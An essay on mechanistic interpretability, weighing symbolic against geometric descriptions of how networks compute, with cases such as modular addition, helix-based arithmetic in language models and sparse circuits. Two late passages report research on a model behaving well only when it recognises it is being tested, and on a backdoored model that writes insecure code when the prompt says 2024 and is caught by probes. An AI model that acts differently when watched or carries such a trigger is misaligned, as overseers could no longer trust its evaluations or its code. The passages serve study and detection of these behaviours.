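A fair reply to the first claim is that methods can also fail, and that a failure is informative, though it doesn't show which structure would have fitted. When the bag of words didn't fit the networks that reversed lists, the researchers learned that order mattered. Some methods also don't require choosing a particular structure in advance. *Principal component analysis*, or PCA, finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. But people who use PCA usually assume that these directions matter most, which is sometimes false.

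The second claim describes what researchers usually do, but they don't have to work that way. Some test a structure on other tasks, though these tests are limited to tasks someone has thought of.

The objection to the conclusion is more serious. If a description predicts the network's answers and the results of interventions, perhaps the remaining activity does nothing and an explanation is right to omit it. This is often true of a small network trained for one task. But the remaining activity might matter only on other tasks or on inputs the network gets wrong, or it might provide a second route to the same answer. The argument therefore gives us a reason to check whether a description of a given network has missed anything that matters, but doesn't show that it has. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count false confidence from partial understanding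 among the risks of studying networks' mechanisms.

Arithmetic is a good test of what a search for symbols can miss, because people already know a symbolic procedure for it and will be tempted to look for that one.

### Adding by turning dials

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping at 113. The obvious symbolic description is that the network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more.

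The network's activity looked quite different. It represented each number as an angle on a dial, combined the two angles, and compared the result with the angle for each possible answer. It mainly used five dials at once, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial with frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn. The score for a possible answer c is roughly:

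score(c) = sum over the five dials of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here αₖ is the network's weight for dial k. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single dial would not separate the answers well. On the dial with frequency 14, an answer 8 too low has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's, but on the dial with frequency 35 its cosine is −0.99. Adding the dials together leaves only the right answer with a high score.

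Angles wrap around after a full turn, so this procedure never has to check whether the total has reached 113. Someone who expected that check could probably still seem to find it with a flexible enough alignment map, since such maps can supply variables that a network doesn't compute. They would then have a rule that predicts every answer, but they wouldn't know that the network uses angles.

### Clocks, pizzas and the networks left out

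Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the Clock and argued that similar networks use a different one. They trained a transformer to add numbers from 0 to 58, with its attention fixed to draw equally on both inputs. This makes it difficult for the network to multiply the two inputs together, which the Clock requires to add angles.

In the procedure called the Pizza, the network averages the positions of the two numbers on the dial and works out which line through the centre the midpoint falls on. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, though it is closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint doesn't identify their sum. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although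 the sums are 8 and 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but a Pizza network should give the right answer a lower score when its inputs are nearly opposite, and this network did.

When the researchers isolated one dial at a time, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in this network's output scores, and the Pizza formula accounted for about 99%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula might easily have accepted 75% as a decent fit and treated the rest as noise.

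The two procedures may be less distinct than they seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In both, the inputs to a group of hidden units with the same frequency formed the filled disc expected of the Pizza. The researchers then trained hundreds of networks, found the two designs almost indistinguishable in this respect, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Zhong's group had relied mostly on the networks' output scores and on how those scores responded to small changes in the inputs, so the groups disagree partly because they examined different parts of the network. In both accounts, the network arrives at an angle for the sum, but the method differs.

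Both groups were looking for circular arrangements of the numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong's paper as part of the evidence. But of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisting curve in three dimensions. The researchers left the non-circular networks out of their main comparison and analysed them only briefly. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had imperfect circles. Even so, most of these networks added perfectly by a procedure the paper doesn't explain.

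### What "it adds by carrying" would hide

Language models learn ordinary addition from text. Three groups of researchers have looked inside these models for the procedure they use to add, and none found the method taught in school.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models' vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 lie roughly on a *helix*, here meaning a straight line combined with several circles. Position along the line tracks the number's size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so position on the circle of 10 gives the last digit. For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees on that circle and the 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by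 rotating these helices, as in the Clock.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual hidden units instead. For 226 − 68, one unit in Llama 3 was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all answers in that range. Other units responded to patterns such as an even first number. Each unit raised the right answer's score slightly, and together they usually gave it the highest score. Nikankin's group called this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules without an overall procedure.

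The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum at about 92. Another determined that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

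The school method predicts nearly all of these models' correct answers, and the last model's own explanation seems to confirm it. Anyone who accepted it would overlook the rough estimate and the circles, and would also mispredict the models' mistakes. For 31 + 52, which is 83, a model that carried when it shouldn't would answer 93, but no carrying error could produce 73, because the tens digits already add up to 8. A model that combined the last digit 3 with a rough estimate of 77 could well answer 73, the nearest number ending in 3.

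Research on arithmetic often excludes such mistakes. GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, got about 80% of the sums right, and they ran their interventions only on those. Nikankin's group also used only correct answers to find the units involved in arithmetic, though they later compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. On average, more heuristics applied when the model was wrong, although the group had suspected that too few did, but those heuristics gave the right answer slightly less support.

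The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The first two papers both study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A unit that responds to even numbers could use the circle that repeats every 2, and a unit that responds to a range of results could rely mainly on the line. Similarly, the line and the circle that repeats every 100 could supply Claude's rough estimate, and the circle that repeats every 10 could supply the last digit. If so, the helix describes how a model stores numbers, and the heuristics describe how its units use them.

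Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of tolerance in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that a network need not have one true division into parts, and that different divisions may suit different purposes, as a biologist may study either a cell or an organ. This view allows descriptions in terms of both helices and heuristics. It doesn't justify saying that a model carries digits when it has no variable for the carry, because that claim would wrongly predict the result of an intervention.

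Researchers still disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. If it performs one rotation for all sums, disturbing that rotation should affect all sums in much the same way. If it uses a bag of heuristics, removing one type should mainly affect the sums it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues found roughly the second pattern. When they switched off one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems usually fell by less.

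Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence for rotation is that the vector at the end of the problem fits a helix for the sum. This shows how the model stores the answer, but many heuristics together could produce the same vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark also analyzed individual units, which bears more directly on how the model computes the sum. Both groups studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token. The school method needs separate digits, so a model that reads digits one at a time might be more likely to carry.

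### Counting along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines of a fixed width. A simple symbolic description is that the model counts the characters so far, subtracts that count from the line width, and starts a new line if the next word won't fit in the remaining space.

The model tracked the count as a position along a curve in activation space. It also had a curve for the width of the line. Attention heads rotated one curve relative to the other, so that the two positions matched strongly when the line was nearly full. No single unit or direction represented the count. A learned dictionary of directions split the count curve into many separate items, each active over a range of counts. We would expect this from a method that reports discrete items, whether or not the network itself uses them.

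"It counts and subtracts" is still a good description of what the model computes, but as a description of the procedure, it leaves out some odd failures. Gurnee and colleagues found that inserting certain characters, such as @@, could disrupt the model's estimate of where the line should end. If the model simply added 1 for each character, @@ would have the same effect as any other two characters.

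### Simple features take up more room

Bias can come from training as well as from the people who choose a method, because training may make some features much easier to see than others. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report several features of the same input. Some features were simple, such as one that a network could compute by adding up inputs, while others required combining inputs in a more complicated way. The networks learned all of them equally well, and the task made them equally important. But the simple features accounted for much more of the variation in the hidden layers, and so did features learned earlier.

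PCA can discard a feature that affects the output as much as the one it keeps. Suppose a layer stores two unrelated features, A and B, each equally often 1 or −1. It stores A as 3 or −3 along one direction, and B as 1 or −1 along another. The variance is 9 for A and 1 for B, so A accounts for 90% of the total. If the next layer multiplies the first direction by 1 and the second by 3, both features affect the output equally. But a researcher who used PCA and kept enough directions to explain 90% of the variance would keep A and discard B, treating half of what determines the output as noise.

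Even with this bias, a rule that depends on a simple feature will be easy to find. But many of the relations that interest people who look for symbols are complicated in the relevant sense. Whether two inputs match is one example, because no threshold on a single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives the right answer for all four pairs of 0s and 1s. A search guided by variance is therefore likely to find the two inputs before the comparison between them.

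### The opposite mistake

People who expect only statistics or geometry can miss symbolic structure too. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that did modular multiplication, which means multiplying two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They assumed that the networks used procedures based on sine waves, as for addition. But they found a mixture of all frequencies instead of a few clear ones, which suggested that multiplication was much messier than addition.

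In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that the mess came from listing the numbers in the wrong order. For example, when the first six powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are divided by 7, the remainders are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. This list includes every number from 1 to 6 once, and a number's position in it, counting from 0, is its *discrete logarithm*. We can multiply numbers by adding their positions. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their positions, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9, which wraps round to 3 because there are six positions. The number in position 3 is 6, which is the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7.

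Now suppose that a hidden unit is on for even positions and off for odd ones.

| Order of the numbers | Activation of the unit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | on, on, off, on, off, off |
| 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | on, off, on, off, on, off |

In the usual order, the unit seems erratic. In the order of the powers of 3, it simply alternates.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and analysed it with the numbers in their usual order and then ordered by discrete logarithm. In the usual order, none of its 512 hidden units responded mainly to a single frequency. In the logarithmic order, 496 did. The network therefore seems to replace each number with its discrete logarithm, add the logarithms using sine waves, and convert the result back. Earlier researchers had missed the exact algebraic rule for relabelling the numbers that reveals these sine waves. The evidence comes from patterns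 in the weights and activations rather than from interventions, and only about 80% of the networks trained from different starting points showed the same mechanism. Still, the difference between 0 and 496 units is hard to attribute to chance.

Sine waves may also hide a more familiar piece of number theory, the Chinese remainder theorem. It lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks that add do something similar. Each hidden unit narrows the answer down to a set of numbers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract procedure, which the researchers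 call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. It is only approximate because 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split into smaller factors, and the sets have fuzzy edges instead of exact remainders.

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) gives an extreme example, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step follows an exact rule, but the intermediate values look random to anyone without the key. The example shows that the absence of a visible pattern is weak evidence against exact operations on symbols, although nobody thinks that trained networks encrypt their activity this way.

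### Checking what is left over

One way to reduce both risks is to test rival descriptions against each other. A fit of 75% was hard to judge until another formula reached 99%. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their helix with circles alone, a polynomial and the PCA directions. They also fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order. This had no useful effect on the model's answers, so the formula can't fit just anything. Williams and colleagues recommend studying behaviour as well, particularly edge cases and patterns of breakdown that would distinguish one algorithm from another. The rivals should include at least one symbolic and one geometric description, because comparing only curves won't reveal a rule.

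It also helps to measure how much a description leaves unexplained, preferably by the effect on the network's answers, since variance can be misleading. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for one number with the vector for another and recorded how much this raised the score of the answer for the new number. They repeated this on several tasks with simplified versions of the new vector, including a helix version and a PCA version with nine components each.

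| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add another number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had about 86% of the effect of the real vector, more than PCA had. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix had only about 66%, while PCA had about 85%. The vector must therefore contain something useful for multiplication that the helix leaves out, and this could not be seen from the addition result. Kantamneni and Tegmark limit their claim to addition and allow that the models may use other structure for other tasks.

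Finally, researchers can test what the leftover activity does by removing it, and then by keeping it and removing the part they have explained. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the output scores except the components for the five dials, the network's *loss*, a measure of its error, fell by 70% from an already tiny value. When they instead removed the ten directions that carried the dials from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. This is strong evidence that the leftover activity contributed nothing to the right answers.

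The same test gave a different result earlier in training. The network first memorised the 30% of number pairs in its training data, then gradually developed the dials while the memorised answers remained. Someone who searched only for dials during that period would have found them forming, even though the network still failed on new pairs. Keeping only the five dials reduced the error before the whole network's error began to fall, which suggests that the network's other activity was causing many of the mistakes.

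Tests that remove some of a network's activity are easier on a network that does only one thing. Nanda's network only does addition, so any activity that doesn't help with addition is useless. In a language model, such activity may be essential for multiplication, for dates or for deciding where a line ends. Researchers who remove it should therefore also measure the effect on other tasks and on ordinary text.

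## When a symbolic description is worth its cost

A description can be exactly right but too obscure to be useful. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network to read a list of numbers and output, at each step, the sum of the last five. They then automatically converted the network into Python code. One version of the code has five variables, which start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them with lines such as "next_d = -b+e-x+472". Its output is 483 − d. When the first number x arrives, d becomes 11 + 0 − x + 472, or 483 − x, so the output is x, which is the correct sum so far. The later steps are also correct, but hardly anyone could tell from the code what it is for. When the researchers rewrote the network's weights in a simpler, equivalent form before converting it, they got a program that stores the last five numbers and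 adds them up.

The two programs give the same answers and both come from the network's own hidden states, but only one is worth having. Conversely, a rough rule that nobody has tested on the network may still point to a fault that matters. Whether a description is legitimate is therefore a separate question from whether it is worth finding, which depends on what someone wants to do with it.

### What each purpose needs

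If you have a network, you can usually find out what it will do with an input by running it. A symbolic description helps with prediction when running the network isn't enough, for instance when someone has to judge how it will behave on a whole class of inputs before any of them arrive. The description then needs high fidelity to the network's outputs across that class. It doesn't have to be faithful to the network's actual procedure, though a faithful description is more likely to stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

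A description can be much less accurate and still help us find faults. If it suggests that a network goes wrong on some input, we can run the network on that input to check, so a false alarm wastes little effort. Weiss's group found errors in the email network this way, although the machine they extracted described the network poorly.

The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), which describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network predicted best. But a program that learned if-then rules from the same kind of records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care,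 where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

A separate program had found that rule in the data rather than in the network, and the researchers reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern. They decided not to use the network on patients because they could have corrected it for asthma but not for similar patterns nobody had noticed. The rule was untested as a description of the network and covered only one illness, but it was valuable because a doctor could see at once what was wrong with it.

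Editing a network requires a description that correctly identifies causes, but only in the part being edited. McCoy's group used such a description to edit single words in GPT-OSS, though this took a lot of computation. But a description of one part isn't enough to predict what else an edit will affect.

Proof is the most demanding purpose, because a single exception defeats it. The description must cover every input in the stated range, and its error must be zero or have a known limit. Michaud and colleagues extracted a program from a network that adds binary numbers. They then used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far outside the test set. But the proof covers only the program, and the network might still go wrong on a very long sum. Getting the guarantee therefore requires running the program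 instead, or also proving that the two always agree.

In science, a formula extracted from a network may not need to match the network, because a physicist wants a formula that is true of the world. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer and colleagues (2020) trained networks on simulated particles. For each pair of particles, the network computed a vector, and it used the sum of these vectors to predict how each particle would move. The researchers then searched for short formulas that fit these vectors, a method called *symbolic regression*, and recovered the force laws they had built into the simulations. From a simulation of dark matter, they obtained a new formula for estimating the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The formula predicted better than the network on data unlike the training data. Its differences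 from the network were therefore an advantage, though they would have invalidated a proof about the network that relied on the formula.

Those networks were built so that influences act between pairs and add up, which was already part of the answer. Physicists also had good reason to expect a short formula. Without such a reason, a search for one may take a long time and find nothing.

### Thirty-two programs from sixty-two networks

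Michaud and colleagues are among the few to have counted how often a search succeeds. They wrote 62 tasks on lists of whole numbers or binary digits, and for each they looked for the smallest recurrent network that made no mistakes on 65,536 test examples. Their method then grouped the network's hidden states into clusters, tried to represent each cluster as a few whole numbers or binary digits, and searched for short formulas for the transitions between clusters. In the network for binary addition, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carry. This network adds by carrying, as children are taught to, unlike the language models that add with circles and rough estimates.

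The method produced a fully correct program for 32 tasks and failed on 30. The failures often lay very close to the successes.

| Kind of task | Program found | No program found |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Keep a running total that wraps round | at 3 | at 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Say whether the number of 1s is odd | last 2 digits, last 3, all so far | last 4 digits |

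In some failures the clusters were slightly blurred, so a few entries in the transition table were wrong. A person could still find the rule, but the automatic search couldn't. In other failures the network had no clusters. For example, networks kept a continuously varying quantity to decide which of several numbers had appeared most often, but the method assumes a finite list of states.

A success rate of about one half also makes the method look better than it is. The researchers had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, and they had written the tasks themselves, so they already knew a rule for each one. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to write the program. It solved 30 of the tasks, including 19 of the 32 that their own method had solved. The rules for those 19 could therefore be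 guessed from examples, without looking inside the network. The other 13 are better evidence that looking inside is useful, though the language models of 2026 could probably guess some of those rules too.

### Building a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to relying on explanations of black-box models, at least where lives or liberty are at stake. She points out that an explanation which agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and nobody can tell which one. If it agreed every time, it could replace the model. She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. In one of her examples, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts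 whether someone will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

She seems to be right for tables of this kind. Caruana's group reanalyzed the pneumonia records using a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus terms for some pairs of facts. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and it clearly showed the asthma pattern and similar ones for other illnesses. A doctor could delete the misleading part of the model and keep the rest.

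Her argument is weaker for language. Nobody has written a readable model that can hold a conversation or fix a bug, so there is no substitute for the network. The dilemma about fidelity also concerns explanations used in place of a model. Someone who uses a description to find faults isn't relying on it for decisions, and can check each suspected fault against the network itself.

### Can anyone understand a large network?

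Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers can compress a large network into mechanisms small enough for a person to grasp. At one byte per weight, a model with 20 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes. The text of a 300-page book takes up about 600 kilobytes, so explaining the model in a book that long would mean compressing it by a factor of about 33,000.

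The calculation is less of a problem if we want to explain only one behaviour. Much of a language model's size probably goes on storing facts, and we can leave out facts about Paris when we explain how the model closes a quotation. But it is harder to leave parts out if we want to show that a model has no hidden way of doing harm.

Some of the people who had worked hardest on the problem came to a similar view of complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds with five dials, runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems in present models that stand in for problems expected in later ones, and try the simplest methods first.

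The team's main evidence was its own experience with sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries of directions. It had spent much of 2024 making them reproduce a model's activations more accurately, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from trying them on tasks. It had expected classifiers built from dictionary items to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The dictionaries were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's record of which people and places it has stored facts about.

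The leading example in Nanda (2025), a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly on tests of whether it would act harmfully, but it had also become good at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this *steering vector* while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers had no account of how the model recognises a test, and the more elaborate dictionaries did no better than one pair of prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the intervention may itself cause some of the bad behaviour, which is hard to rule out without knowing more about what the vector does.

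A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for, least of all within ten years. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a longer reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can take many attempts and leave a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He also thinks that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. He acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has proposed.

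One reader of Gao's post replied that we can't completely understand a model even with respect to a single question. To be certain of the answer, we would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which would require understanding the rest of the network in full detail. This objection seems correct if the goal is certainty. Gao could settle for answers that are more reliable than those from testing, but then, as the reader says, it is unclear how his programme differs from the pragmatic one. The two sides would disagree mostly about how long to wait for results.

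### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's own research falls between explaining opaque networks and doing without them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them.

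For 20 simple tasks, the group looked for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it, and its circuit has nine connections. One unit is active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

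A circuit for brackets shows how such a description can be useful. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and takes their average over all the text so far. Two brackets make up a fifth of ten tokens but only a fiftieth of a hundred, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who had settled for the more obvious summary, that the model counts how deeply the list is nested, would have had no reason to try long lists.

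This method takes a lot of labor and computing. Gao and colleagues picked three of the 20 tasks because they looked simple and explained them by hand, which took one researcher about a day per circuit. Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers say that the method can't produce or fully explain a leading model. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect something similar. To partly address these limits, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. They describe these results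 as preliminary.

Later work has extended the idea without removing its drawbacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a paper of July 2026, reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. Barez and colleagues still found in 2026 that the ambitious programme's results come mainly from small, controlled settings. They recommend the pragmatic programme for immediate safety measures and the ambitious one for guaranteeing that a particular harmful behaviour is absent. However, such a guarantee needs a nearly complete description of the model, and nobody has one for a large model.

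In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory of training whose laws predict broad statistics, and they expect it to support the study of mechanisms. Such a theory might explain why networks tend to learn certain kinds of procedure, but we could not use it to identify which rule a particular network has learned.

### Cheaper ways to find out

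For many purposes, people don't need an algorithmic description of a model. Behavioural tests are the obvious place to start, because they only require running the model and checking its answers, so they can cover thousands of cases quickly. They can show what a model does, but not that it will never do something else. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

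A probe that later researchers trained did much better. It detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, without any account of how the model chose what code to write, which makes probes practical for monitoring. But those researchers knew that there was a trigger to look for, and detecting it did not remove it. Removing it would require knowing which part of the network to change.

A partial description is often a sensible compromise between a probe and a full algorithm. The description of the bracket circuit covers only one decision in one model, but it was enough to predict a failure that tests on short lists would have missed.

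### Deciding whether to search

A few questions settle most cases. The table applies them to a network that adds binary numbers and one that classifies moles in photographs as cancerous or not.

| Question | Adding binary numbers | Judging photographs of moles |
|---|---|---|
| What would we do with the description? | Prove that every sum is right | Find out whether the network relies on something irrelevant |
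| Is there reason to expect a short, exact rule? | Yes, people already use one | No, specialists can't state one that decides every case |
| Which errors could we accept? | None | Many, as long as we can check each suspicion |
| Would something cheaper do? | Yes, an ordinary program | Often, by altering photographs and comparing the answers |
| Could the rule replace the network? | Yes | Probably not without losing accuracy |

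A search for a symbolic description of addition will probably succeed and give an exact result, but we hardly need that result because anyone can write the program directly. Such a search is mainly useful for testing methods or learning how networks compute. Searching is most useful where an exact rule probably exists and nobody knows it, as with the dark matter formula.

For the moles, looking for a complete set of rules would probably waste months. It is more promising to ask whether the network treats rulers as a sign of cancer, which it could have learned because doctors may be more likely to put a ruler beside a mole that worries them. To test this, we can paint the ruler out of some photographs, add one to others, and see whether the network's answers change. If they do, a probe could show where the network records the ruler, and an intervention there could show whether removing that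 record fixes the answers. Rudin would rather begin with a different kind of network that compares parts of the photograph with parts of earlier photographs and shows the doctor which ones it matched. If such a network is accurate enough, it is the better choice, but someone should still run the ruler test on it.
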